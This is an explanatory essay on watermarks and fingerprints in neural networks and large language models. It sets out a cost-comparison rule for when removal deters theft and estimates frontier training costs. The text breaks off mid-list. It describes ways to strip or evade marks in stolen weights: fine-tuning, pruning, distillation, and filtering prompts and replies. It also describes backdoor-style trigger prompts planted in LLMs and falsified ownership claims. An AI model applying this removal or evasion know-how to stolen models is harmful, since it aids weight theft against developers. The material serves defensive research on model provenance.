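# Judging model watermarks by what removal costs compared with retraining

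## What a model watermark is and what a thief can do about it

A model watermark is a mark that a developer deliberately puts into a machine-learning model to recognise copies of it later. The idea comes from the hidden marks in photographs, films and music, and the motive is the same, since the original costs a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a reported figure of over $100 million for training GPT-4, one of OpenAI's large language models (LLMs). The trained model is a set of files, so anyone who gets hold of the files has the model.

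The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program runs examples through the model, scores how wrong the outputs are (the score is called the "loss"), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, repeating this a very large number of times. Fine-tuning is more training on a finished model, usually with much less data, to adapt it to a particular job. Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, so that the second gains much of the first's ability without copying its weights. A developer can insert a watermark during any of these processes, and a thief can use fine-tuning or distillation to remove one.

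The terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" can both confuse newcomers. The better-known kind of AI watermark is a pattern in generated text that shows whether a certain model wrote it. A model-level check, as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) puts the distinction, establishes whether a suspect model derives from a protected one, and only this check is relevant to stolen weights. In their survey, Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for patterns a model already has from its architecture and training, and call anything inserted a watermark. Many researchers also call inserted patterns fingerprints, though these serve the same purpose as watermarks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) puts both kinds under "model fingerprinting", and researchers have called training a model to give preset answers to secret prompts both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking".

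### A mark in the weights and a mark in the behaviour

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed was the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They wrote a 256-bit message into the weights of one layer of an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes.

Reading the message is the easier half to explain. The owner averages the layer's filters into a single list of numbers, w, which had 576 entries in this experiment. (Averaging matters because anyone can shuffle the order of the filters without changing what the network does.) The owner also keeps a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of the list by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products:

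b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

To write the message, the researchers added a second term to the loss that grows when these sums have the wrong sign. Training then optimized the weights both to classify pictures well and to encode the message. Large networks have many sets of weights that perform about equally well, so the weights could do both. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test pictures and an unmarked one 8.04%. The test message was all ones, which is no easier to embed than any other message because the random rows are symmetric around zero, and asking for a zero instead only flips the sign of a row. For a model unrelated to the owner's, each bit has a one in two chance of matching, so the chance of all 256 matching is one in 2²⁵⁶.

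The owner needs the suspect model's weights to do this arithmetic, so it is called "white-box" verification. Often the owner can reach only a website or programming interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. The watermark then has to be detectable in the model's behaviour, and the check is called "black-box".

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave the classic example in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (one swirl of colour became "automobile"), and mixed them into the training data, two to a batch. A classifier trained without these images would not learn such labels. The marked CIFAR-10 model gave the preset label for all 100 images, while an unmarked model did so for 7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The mark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42%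 without it.

Watermarks for language models use prompts and replies in place of images and labels. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone may download), on up to 24,576 such pairs without much loss of ability. The prompts read like normal user questions, because a thief can spot and drop strings of random tokens. Each reply begins with a word just outside the set the model would most likely have used, so the reply is sensible but uncommon, and the model has to change less to learn it.

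### The detection threshold

In practice, a watermark check rarely gives a perfect score. Fine-tuning or compression may have removed part of the watermark, and unrelated models sometimes match by chance. The owner therefore sets a detection threshold in advance and declares the watermark present if the match score is above it.

A current example shows the calculation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, fine-tune a model so that, on questions from one field such as medicine, its concluding sentences follow private patterns of meaning, such as a set way of relating a diagnosis to the clinical evidence. The same pattern can appear in different words and different grammar. To check a suspect they ask it M = 100 questions and count the answers that fit a pattern. Tests on unmarked models put the chance of an accidental fit at no more than p₀ = 0.0295 per answer, so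 an innocent model should produce about three. They want to accuse an innocent model at most once in a thousand times (α = 0.001), and a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives a safe threshold:

M p₀ + √((M/2) ln(1/α)) = 2.95 + 18.58 ≈ 22.

The owner claims the model only if more than 22 answers fit. This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose, and an exact binomial calculation with the same numbers would allow a claim at ten. The higher threshold makes false accusations less likely, but it also helps a thief, who only has to push the count down to 22 and doesn't have to erase the mark.

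Using more secret pairs eases this conflict. Nasery and colleagues show that if an unrelated model gives each preset reply with probability at most 1/k, claiming ownership when more than m of M pairs match carries a false-accusation risk of at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²). With k = 3, as in their experiments, and a threshold of half the pairs, the bound is exp(−M/18), or about 4 in 1,000 for 100 pairs and less than one in 10²⁴ for 1,000 pairs. An owner with 1,000 pairs can lose nearly half of them and still claim ownership with very little risk of a false accusation.

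Researchers disagree on how much risk of a false match to accept. In *SoK*, a large comparison of image-model watermarks, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured accidental matches on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a much bigger picture collection. They set each threshold so that an innocent model would cross it about one time in twenty, which for Uchida's scheme meant about 58 matching bits out of 100. That risk is fifty times what Sun and colleagues allow, and too high to support a lawsuit. However, a lower threshold also makes removal harder, because the remover has to destroy more of the mark to get below it. A claim that a mark was removed therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported.

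These calculations cover only matches that arise by chance. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines accusers who cheat. In query-based schemes, a judge compares a suspect model's answers with the accuser's secret set, and a dishonest accuser can fill that set with inputs that fool most models for the same task in the same way. Such false claims succeeded against every scheme tested, including claims against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service, even when the accuser had to register its evidence with a timestamp before the suspect model existed. A judge can respond by calibrating the threshold on known copies instead of independent models, but this raises the threshold so much that a real thief can get below it with modest changes to the stolen model.

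### The thief's choices

The simplest thing a thief can do with copied weights is run the model unchanged. The owner can check for a watermark only by querying the copy or obtaining its files, so a thief who uses the model privately may never have to deal with the watermark.

A thief who offers the model to the public can try to remove the mark by changing the weights until the match score falls below the threshold, while keeping the model good enough to be useful. The obvious method is further training, but the thief can also delete or round weights, or distill the stolen model into a new one. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models in four ways, with as much data and as many passes as the original training. Marks present from the start of training mostly survived, while marks added to a finished model sometimes faded badly. Lukas and colleagues later ran a much wider set of attacks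 on eleven schemes, including Adi's and Uchida's. They counted a removal as successful if the score fell below the threshold and the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. Every scheme failed against at least one attack, and although no single attack defeated them all, combinations did. These results come from image classifiers, but the lesson about testing applies to other models too. If a mark has only survived its inventors' own attacks, that is weak evidence that it is hard to remove.

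In distillation, the student model starts with its own weights, so a message written into the teacher's weights should not be expected to reappear there. A mark in the teacher's behaviour can still carry over if the student learns the marked habit along with everything else. Sun and colleagues found that their patterns of meaning crossed the detection threshold in a student model when only 5% of its distillation data came from the marked field.

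A thief who evades a watermark keeps the marked weights but filters the model's inputs or outputs, so that the owner's secret prompts never reach the model or its telltale replies never get out in recognisable form. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes and defeated most of them this way, with little harm to ordinary users. The schemes were weak partly because of their matching rules. Some verifiers require the reply to begin with exactly the preset text, so a small change to the reply defeats them. A more lenient rule, such as accepting a keyword anywhere in the reply, is harder to evade but raises the risk of a false match with an innocent model. Evasion works only against black-box checks. If the owner or a court ever obtains the weights, any mark that can be read from them is still there.

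The last choice is to do without the stolen copy. The would-be thief can train a model, distil one from a public service's answers, rent access to one, or download an open-weight model. Unless a behavioural mark survives distillation, none of these models carries the owner's mark, so there is nothing to remove.

### Evidence, not a lock

Within those limits, a watermark can support a claim of ownership and show which copy leaked. These are separate abilities, as *ZK-Trace* (2026) stresses, and surviving modification is a third. A mark that records only its own presence (a "zero-bit" mark) can help to prove ownership, but tracing requires a different identifier in each copy, which a 256-bit message can easily hold. A developer who shares a model with a handful of partners can fine-tune a separate mark into each copy. If the model then appears on a public site, as has happened with a model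 shared under early access, the mark identifies the partner whose copy it was. Partners can pool their copies and compare them to find the differences, so tracing schemes need extra protection against collusion.

A black-box check reveals the secret prompt to whoever runs the suspect model, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues advise owners to assume that a prompt-response pair is public, and useless, once they have tested it. This is one reason to insert thousands of pairs into a model.

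A watermark cannot stop a stolen model from running, and the copy works as well as the original even with the watermark in place. Lukas and colleagues defend watermarks as a deterrent, arguing that theft is difficult to prevent and more feasible to detect. Watermarks can deter only thieves who have something to fear from detection.

### Why no mark is safe from everyone

Adi and colleagues define an unremovable watermark through a game. An attacker receives the marked model and the public half of the verification key, and wins by producing a model that is about as accurate but fails the check. The accuracy condition stops the attacker from winning with a useless unmarked model. But the attacker could still ignore the stolen model and train an accurate one from scratch, and no watermark design can prevent this because the new model never contained the mark. Adi and colleagues could therefore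 prove their scheme secure only by capping the attacker's running time well below what it takes to train an equally accurate model.

Other papers limit the thief in different ways. Lukas and colleagues allow unlimited computing power but restrict labelled data, since a thief with plenty of labelled data could train a model instead of stealing one. Nasery and colleagues, in their work on evasion, assume that the thief has no other language model of the same quality. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a similar limit to prove that, for a certain family of learning problems, an unremovable watermark exists if the owner has enough computation to learn the task and the remover does not.

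Limits on a thief's time, data, computation or access to a rival model all exclude a thief who could have made an equal model anyway, and every watermark fails against that thief. Against anyone else, a watermark's security depends on how the resources needed to remove it compare with those needed to get an equal model without one.

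## Stating the standard as a cost comparison

The simplest rule based on that comparison is the retraining standard, under which a watermark is good enough if removing it costs at least as much as training an equally good model. Nobody gains by removing such a watermark, because training a new model costs no more and leaves no watermark. This idea recurs in the security proofs in the watermarking literature, but the proofs mostly leave out other things a thief would care about, such as the price of data and the risk of getting caught.

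### The comparison inside the proofs

Adi and colleagues build the comparison into their definition of a good mark. They call a mark "persistent" if starting from the marked model saves no time in producing an accurate model without the mark. If a procedure can turn the marked model into an accurate, unmarked one in time t, it must also produce an accurate model in time t from any other model, even a useless one, so the procedure amounts to training from scratch.

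Their proof that the mark is unremovable then takes two steps. The researchers first show that the public half of the verification key, which the remover also holds, doesn't help. It contains only sealed commitments to the secret images and labels, and swapping them one by one for commitments to unrelated images makes no noticeable difference to the remover's success. The second step relies on persistency. A fast remover would also be a fast way to train an accurate model from scratch, and the researchers assume that no such way exists.

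The weak point is persistency, which the theorem assumes. For real networks, the only support for it comes from the fine-tuning experiments, which other attacks on the scheme later superseded.

The theorem also measures only time. In the formal model, anyone can look up the correct label for any input, so getting data takes only the time spent asking, whereas real labelled data costs money. A thief might be willing to spend as much computing time on removal as the original training took, because starting from the stolen model still saves the work of collecting and preparing the data. Suppose an equal model would cost $120 million in compute and $80 million in data and staff. A thief who spends $120 million on compute to remove the watermark, and little on anything else, still saves almost $80 million compared with retraining. The comparison therefore has to be in money and include compute,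 data and labour.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of good text. The watermark is a small random number added to each bias in the model's last layer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary has one bias, which makes the model a little more or less likely to choose that token. The owner keeps the list of random numbers as the key. The attacker sees the marked biases but is unsure of the originals, and the proof describes this uncertainty as a bell curve centred on the marked values.

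To remove the mark, the attacker has to move the biases back in one particular direction out of n, without knowing which. Under these assumptions, the attacker must change the biases by nearly √n times as much as the owner did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, and a change close to 224 times the owner's ruins the text. In tests on two open models, OPT-6.7B and OPT-1.3B, the strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50% only after a quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. The proof for detection from text covers only attackers who alter these biases, and the argument for other changes to the weights is informal.

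The cost of removing a watermark has to include lost model quality as well as compute. In these tests, removing the mark meant changing 50,000 numbers, which takes almost no computing, but it left the model useless. Someone who measured the cost in compute alone would wrongly call this mark worthless.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* states the comparison most directly by giving the model's owner and the remover separate computing budgets. The owner trains a model and picks secret test questions that a marked copy should get wrong. Someone who trains an independent model with the owner's budget must be able to answer the questions correctly, which protects honest developers from false accusations. A remover who has the marked model but a smaller budget must still get too many wrong.

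The paper's proof, though, only covers removers with far less computation than training takes. Its main theorem is that if a task takes computation S to learn, then either a watermark exists that withstands removers with less than about √S, or the task allows one of two alternatives (a defence that spots trick questions, or trick questions that fool every model). For a training run of 10²⁴ operations, √S is 10¹², which a single modern AI chip performs in well under a second. The theorem leaves out constants, so this is only a rough illustration.

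For the tasks where the paper proves outright that a watermark exists, the owner's budget grows as d/ε, where d measures the task's complexity and ε is the permitted error rate. The remover's budget is d/100. At an error rate of 1%, and again ignoring constants, the guarantee covers removers with about one ten-thousandth of the owner's budget. The retraining standard requires protection up to the full budget. No proof yet establishes this for a real model, so a developer has to estimate the costs of removal and retraining.

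### Cost to break

Security economists made this kind of estimate before anyone watermarked a neural network. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already judged ciphers by what the best known attack would cost on the cheapest hardware. Because the cost to break is a sum of money, it can be compared with the value of whatever the system protects. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from someone who wants money. Schechter notes in a footnote that this holds only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

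The footnote matters for watermarks because much of the work of beating a new scheme may go into finding a method, which is then cheaper to use on a second model. A method that costs $10 million to develop and works on ten stolen models adds only $1 million to each removal. If somebody publishes it, later thieves get it for free. The words "lowest" and "anyone" also matter, because they set the relevant price at that of the cheapest available method, which the watermark's inventors may never have tried.

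Schechter proposes measuring the cost of breaking a system by offering a reward to anyone who breaks it. If someone claims the reward, the cost is no higher than the reward, and if nobody does, it is probably higher. RSA, a cryptography company, had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. A developer could also offer a reward for removing a watermark, but testers would need a marked model. Because the developer is very unlikely to release the weights it wants to protect, the testers would have to use a smaller model instead.

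*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) adds a model of the thief, based on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. The expected profit from a theft is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the punishment. The punishment is measured in dollars and includes any loot the thief has to give back. Theft stops paying when this profit is less than the cost to break. The model describes people who steal for money and avoid attacks they expect to lose money on. It fits some other attackers badly, because a competitor also gains from the victim's losses, and terrorists value damage for its own sake and may feel they have little to lose.

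What would the thief do without the loot? Carin, Cybenko and Hughes (2008), in *Cybersecurity Strategies*, put this into the calculation, in a method for protecting software and designs that matter to the US Department of Defense. Their adversary wants an asset worth C_IP. The adversary can develop it from scratch for C_D, or spend C_R on reverse-engineering a protected copy, with a chance P_R of success. Reverse-engineering is the better choice when

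P_R C_IP − C_R > C_IP − C_D.

If the attack is certain to work (P_R = 1), the asset's value cancels and the condition becomes C_R < C_D, meaning that the adversary should attack if doing so costs less than developing the asset independently. This is the retraining standard, applied to software a decade before Adi and colleagues applied it to models. The condition is this simple because Carin and colleagues define a critical asset as one that the adversary will either develop or steal. This definition excludes an adversary who gives up, as a model thief might.

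They also treat the cost of an attack as a gamble. In one example, the asset is worth $30,000 and labour costs $60 an hour. An attacker who keeps reconsidering as the hours pass should give up after about 151 hours without success. This plan works only about a quarter of the time, at an expected cost of about $7,895. Removing a watermark can fail as well, so the cost of one successful attempt understates what removal costs.

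### The rule

A rational thief who already has a watermarked model will run it as it is, remove the watermark first, or use a replacement model, whichever is worth the most. The example figures in the table are invented, with money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the stolen model to the thief, if nobody interferes | 300 |
| V_alt | Value of the best replacement | 300 |
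| B | Cost of the replacement | 200 |
| F | Fallback: what the thief can gain without the stolen model | 100 |
| S | Saving: what the stolen model is worth beyond the fallback | 200 |
| R | Cost of stripping the mark, failed attempts included | 1 |
| ΔV | Value the model loses in the process | 20 |
| p | Chance of getting caught with the mark in place | 0.6 |
| p′ | Chance of getting caught after stripping it | 0 |
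| L | Loss if caught, including the loss of the model | 400 |

The fallback and the saving are

F = max(0, V_alt − B) and S = V − F.

The fallback can't go below zero because nobody has to build a replacement that costs more than it is worth. The thief's options then have these values:

- run the marked model: V − pL
- strip the mark first: V − ΔV − R − p′L
- use the fallback: F

The mark deters the thief only if the fallback is at least as good as both ways of using the stolen model. Rearranged, this means that both of the following must hold:

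pL ≥ S and R + ΔV + p′L ≥ S.

Papers about removal rarely discuss the condition on pL at length, but a mark can fail it even if no one tries to remove the mark. For example, p is close to zero for a thief who runs the model in private. The other condition covers removal, and it also covers evasion if R is replaced with the cost of building and running the filters.

In the example, the thief would gain 300 − 240 = $60 million by running the marked model and $100 million by training a replacement, so the mark deters the thief from using the model as it is. But stripping the mark first is worth 300 − 20 − 1 = $279 million, which is $179 million more than training, so the thief strips it. Removal and lost quality together cost $21 million. They would have to cost $200 million for stripping to be worth no more than training.

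The retraining standard is a special case of this rule. Suppose the replacement is as good as the stolen model (V_alt = V) and worth building (B < V). Then F = V − B, and the saving S is B. If stripping the mark also ends all risk of getting caught (p′ = 0), the removal condition becomes R + ΔV ≥ B, or R ≥ B if removal does no damage. The condition on pL must still hold separately.

In practice p′ may be above zero, because an employee might talk or the copy might carry another mark that the thief missed. With the example's figures, a p′ of about 0.45 would be enough to deter the thief. But if p′L alone reaches S, the thief would stay away even from a model with no mark, so the watermark adds no deterrence.

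### Whose costs count

The rule leaves out the cost of the theft because a thief who holds the weights has already paid it, but that cost does affect the decision to steal. Suppose breaking in costs $30 million and stripping the mark costs $180 million in all, instead of $21 million. Before the theft, the plan would cost $30 million to save 200 − 180 = $20 million on training, so a rational thief stays out. Once the thief has the weights, the $30 million is already spent, and stripping the mark is still $20 million cheaper than training. Someone who finds leaked weights online faces the same choice without having paid anything. A developer who counts the cost of the break-in towards the watermark's strength is relying on ordinary security, which has already failed by the time the watermark matters.

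B is what a replacement would cost the thief, which may be very different from what the developer spent. Suppose a group has plenty of money but no team able to train a large model and no substitute it could use. Without the stolen model it would have nothing, so removing the mark is worth the model's full value to it, $300 million. If the developer set B to its own training cost of $200 million, a mark that costs $250 million to remove would pass the retraining standard. This group would still remove it and gain $50 million. The worse a thief's alternatives are, the more the thief will pay for removal, if it can raise the money.

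The model's value also limits how much a mark needs to cost to strip. If an equal model cost $500 million to train, the retraining standard would require a mark that costs $500 million to strip. No rational thief would pay that for a model worth $300 million, so a mark that costs $300 million to strip is enough. When the replacement is equal, the saving is therefore B or V, whichever is smaller. A cheap replacement that is only slightly worse, such as a free download, can reduce the saving much further.

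### What the thief doesn't know

This comparison assumes that the thief knows every quantity in it. A thief can add up the bills for removal and test how much worse the model has become, but the chance of getting caught afterwards is much harder to estimate because the owner keeps the watermark key secret.

*Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) reports an experiment on small watermarked networks that read handwritten digits. The watermark check used 100 secret inputs and allowed up to 42 wrong answers. One attack set half of a network's weights to zero. On average, this caused fewer than one wrong answer to the secret inputs in one network and about 60 in another, where the check failed every time. Both networks still read more than 98% of digits correctly, so a thief without the secret inputs could not have told which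 one had lost its watermark.

Le Merrer and colleagues expect this uncertainty to discourage thieves, because each further attempt risks damaging the model and none is guaranteed to work. They also informally compare an attack with the thief's fallback when they disregard any attack that pushes accuracy below 95%, reasoning that a thief would rather use a less accurate but legitimate model. Their point about discouragement is plausible, but it remains a guess about how people behave because the experiments tested only networks.

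The rule gives some idea of how much the uncertainty is worth. Suppose the thief believes that removal worked with probability q, and that if it failed, the risk of getting caught is unchanged. Then p′ = (1 − q)p. If q is 0.5, p′ is 0.3 and the expected loss is $120 million. Adding $21 million for removal and lost quality brings the total to $141 million, so stripping the mark still pays. The thief gives up only when q falls to about 0.25, where the total reaches $201 million. These figures depend heavily on L. If L is small, it hardly matters to the thief whether the mark is gone.

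A careful thief can also reduce the uncertainty by rehearsing on a similar model or by taking the removal further than is probably necessary. That lowers p′ but raises R and ΔV, so secrecy still costs the thief something. Carin and colleagues model the same problem. Their attacker can't observe which protections are in place or which have already been beaten, and the 151-hour limit applies to an attacker who has to learn this by trial and error.

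Secrecy can also work against the owner. A thief who doesn't suspect a mark will assume p is close to zero and put the model straight into use. The owner may still catch this thief, but the mark won't have deterred them. An owner who wants deterrence should announce that its models carry marks and keep only the key secret.

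## Estimating what a thief saves by taking frontier weights

When an equal replacement is worth building, the thief saves the cost of building it, B. Public figures cover what developers spent on their own models, not what a thief would have to spend, so the practical method is to go through the developers' spending item by item and ask whether a thief with only the weights avoids each expense.

A thief who copies the weights gets the end product of the developer's spending, but not the training code, the data, or the software that runs a large model efficiently across many chips. The weights also don't show which experiments failed or why the developer chose its methods. The thief can fine-tune the stolen model but is hardly any closer to building the next one.

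### The final training run

A thief who would otherwise have trained an equal model saves the whole cost of the final run, which produces the released model. The best-known published figure for that cost comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It lists 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, so the total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million.

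DeepSeek's figure attracted attention because it was so low. The arithmetic holds up, and the main issue is what DeepSeek chose to count. As a check on the arithmetic, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

Closed developers rarely publish chip-hours, so outsiders usually start from an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the training took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money like this:

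cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the chip's maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed achieved during training. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for most training and $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. For a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cost could be anywhere from about $3.6 million to $17 million based on those two ranges alone.

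OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model, in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, had better evidence about the hardware than about the operations. It estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cluster size comes partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Multiplying the low ends together gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.19 billion.

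Developers that own their chips pay less than these rents. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI researchers spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, and found that estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average. They think cloud prices overstate what frontier developers pay. But a thief without a data centre would have to rent, so the cloud price is the better guide for B.

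### Failed runs and experiments

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Developers seldom itemise such work, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for an open model with 32 billion weights, gives enough detail to price one small piece of it. To choose a learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) for one stage of post-training, the model's developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took 36,864 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. They estimate that the whole training timeline cost $2.75 million, but warn that this timeline mostly reflects applying their best recipe and leaves out research ideas that could have made it much longer.

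Denain and Wu compared each company's total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind its released models. R&D compute also includes small-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the totals come from stock-market filings. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

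| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |

OpenAI's total is the least certain. It comes from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

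Taking the weights saves the thief only as much experimenting as it would have needed to build an equal model itself, which may be far less than the developer did. A company behind the frontier can learn from papers and rumours, or train on the leaders' outputs. If that saves a lot of experimenting, such companies should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its Hailuo models aren't counted as final runs.

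Some of the research also goes towards future models. A thief who takes the weights doesn't benefit from that work and would have to pay for their own research to keep up.

### The two accounting conventions

A developer can report the cost of the final run or the cost of the whole development programme. For the three companies above, the whole programme cost between four and ten times as much as the final run, counting compute alone. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the programme behind its $5.576 million run would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute.

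Counting only the final training run understates what the thief saves, which makes the test much easier for a watermark to pass. It also compares unlike things, because the removal cost R includes labour and failed attempts. The estimate of savings should likewise include the failed training attempts that the thief avoids. The final run alone is a fair measure only for a thief who could train the model successfully the first time.

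No closed developer has published the cost of training any 2026 frontier model. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed for a stock-market listing this year. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split between these uses. If final training runs took the same share as at the three companies in the table, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion over the six months, spread across several models.

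These totals are also growing fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for the year at about $50 billion. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, but they show that an estimate based on OpenAI's 2024 budget may be much too low for a current model.

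### Data, staff and time

Data has the widest range of possible prices of any item. Kandpal and Raffel's *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying the people who produced the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. For a run the size of DeepSeek's, that would be $56 million to $5.6 billion.

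Kandpal and Raffel are arguing about what developers ought to pay for training data, and they point out that developers have collected most of it from the internet for almost nothing. A thief could do the same, so stealing the weights saves little of that sum. It may not save much on licences either, since someone willing to steal a model is probably willing to copy books without paying.

Stealing the weights does save a thief the cost of any human labels and reinforcement-learning environments they would otherwise have bought or made. Someone has to create these, and a closed developer might not share them. An environment is a set of tasks with automatic scoring, such as programming problems with tests, on which a model practises. It is unclear how large this saving is, because there seems to be no public breakdown of what any closed frontier developer spends on licences, labels and environments.

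Figures for staff costs are firmer. For the models it examines in most depth, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts R&D staff at 29–49% of the total development cost, chips and related hardware at 47–64%, and energy at 2–6%. Excluding equity given as pay lowers the staff figure to 19–33%. More recent figures are less precise. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Staff therefore accounted for at most 42% of those expenses, and probably a good deal less, because the remainder also covers costs such as marketing.

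A thief without a research team saves the cost of hiring one. A rival company with its own researchers has to pay them anyway, so it saves only the time they would have spent on this model. Both still have to pay engineers to keep the model running.

The thief also gets the model sooner. DeepSeek's main training took less than two months, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took three to five and a half months, not counting preparation. How much this time is worth depends on the thief. A business that would make $5 million a month from the model gains $30 million by avoiding a six-month wait. In the earlier rule, the delay lowers V_alt and so raises the saving. However, a thief who waits can train an equal model for less money.

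### The cost of running the model

The thief still has to pay for hardware, and the amount depends on how many people will use the model. Private use is cheap. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two servers. Renting those 16 chips for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $280,000. The sizes of closed frontier models are secret, but a model ten times larger would cost around $2.8 million a year on the same basis.

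Selling access to the public costs far more. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Until recently, serving took a much larger share of revenue. Research & Development World cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to more than 70%, and later exceeded 85% for one model, Opus 4.8. Some of the improvement presumably comes from software that a thief wouldn't have. If the thief charged half of Anthropic's price and needed twice as much hardware for the same work, it would spend about 60 cents per dollar of revenue on serving.

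Large amounts of secure hardware also cost extra. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. That is roughly $11 per chip-hour, about twice the open-market price. Patel attributes the difference to AI companies' need for scale and for security for their weights and customer data. A thief also has reasons to be careful about whose machines hold the stolen weights.

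Subtracting the hardware bill from the training cost is usually a mistake, because someone who trains an equal model has to pay the same bill to run it. The bill does reduce the model's value V in the earlier rule, which is G − H, where G is what the thief would gain from using the model and H is the cost of the hardware to run it. Leaving aside any gain from getting the model sooner, the hardware bill therefore lowers the saving only when G − H is less than B.

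### Three estimates for GPT-4.5

We use GPT-4.5 because it is a closed, frontier-scale model with published estimates for most of the inputs, though it is no longer a leading model. The table assumes that the thief would otherwise train an equal model. Dollar amounts are in millions, except for the rent.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
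| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Final run | 130 | 390 | 1,190 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 0 | 670 | 3,810 |
| Staff | 0 | 370 | 2,460 |
| Data | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Engineers to get unfamiliar weights running | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **B, net of the extra engineering** | **120** | **1,470** | **7,950** |

The first three rows use Epoch AI's ranges, with the geometric mean of each range in the middle column. The other assumptions are these:

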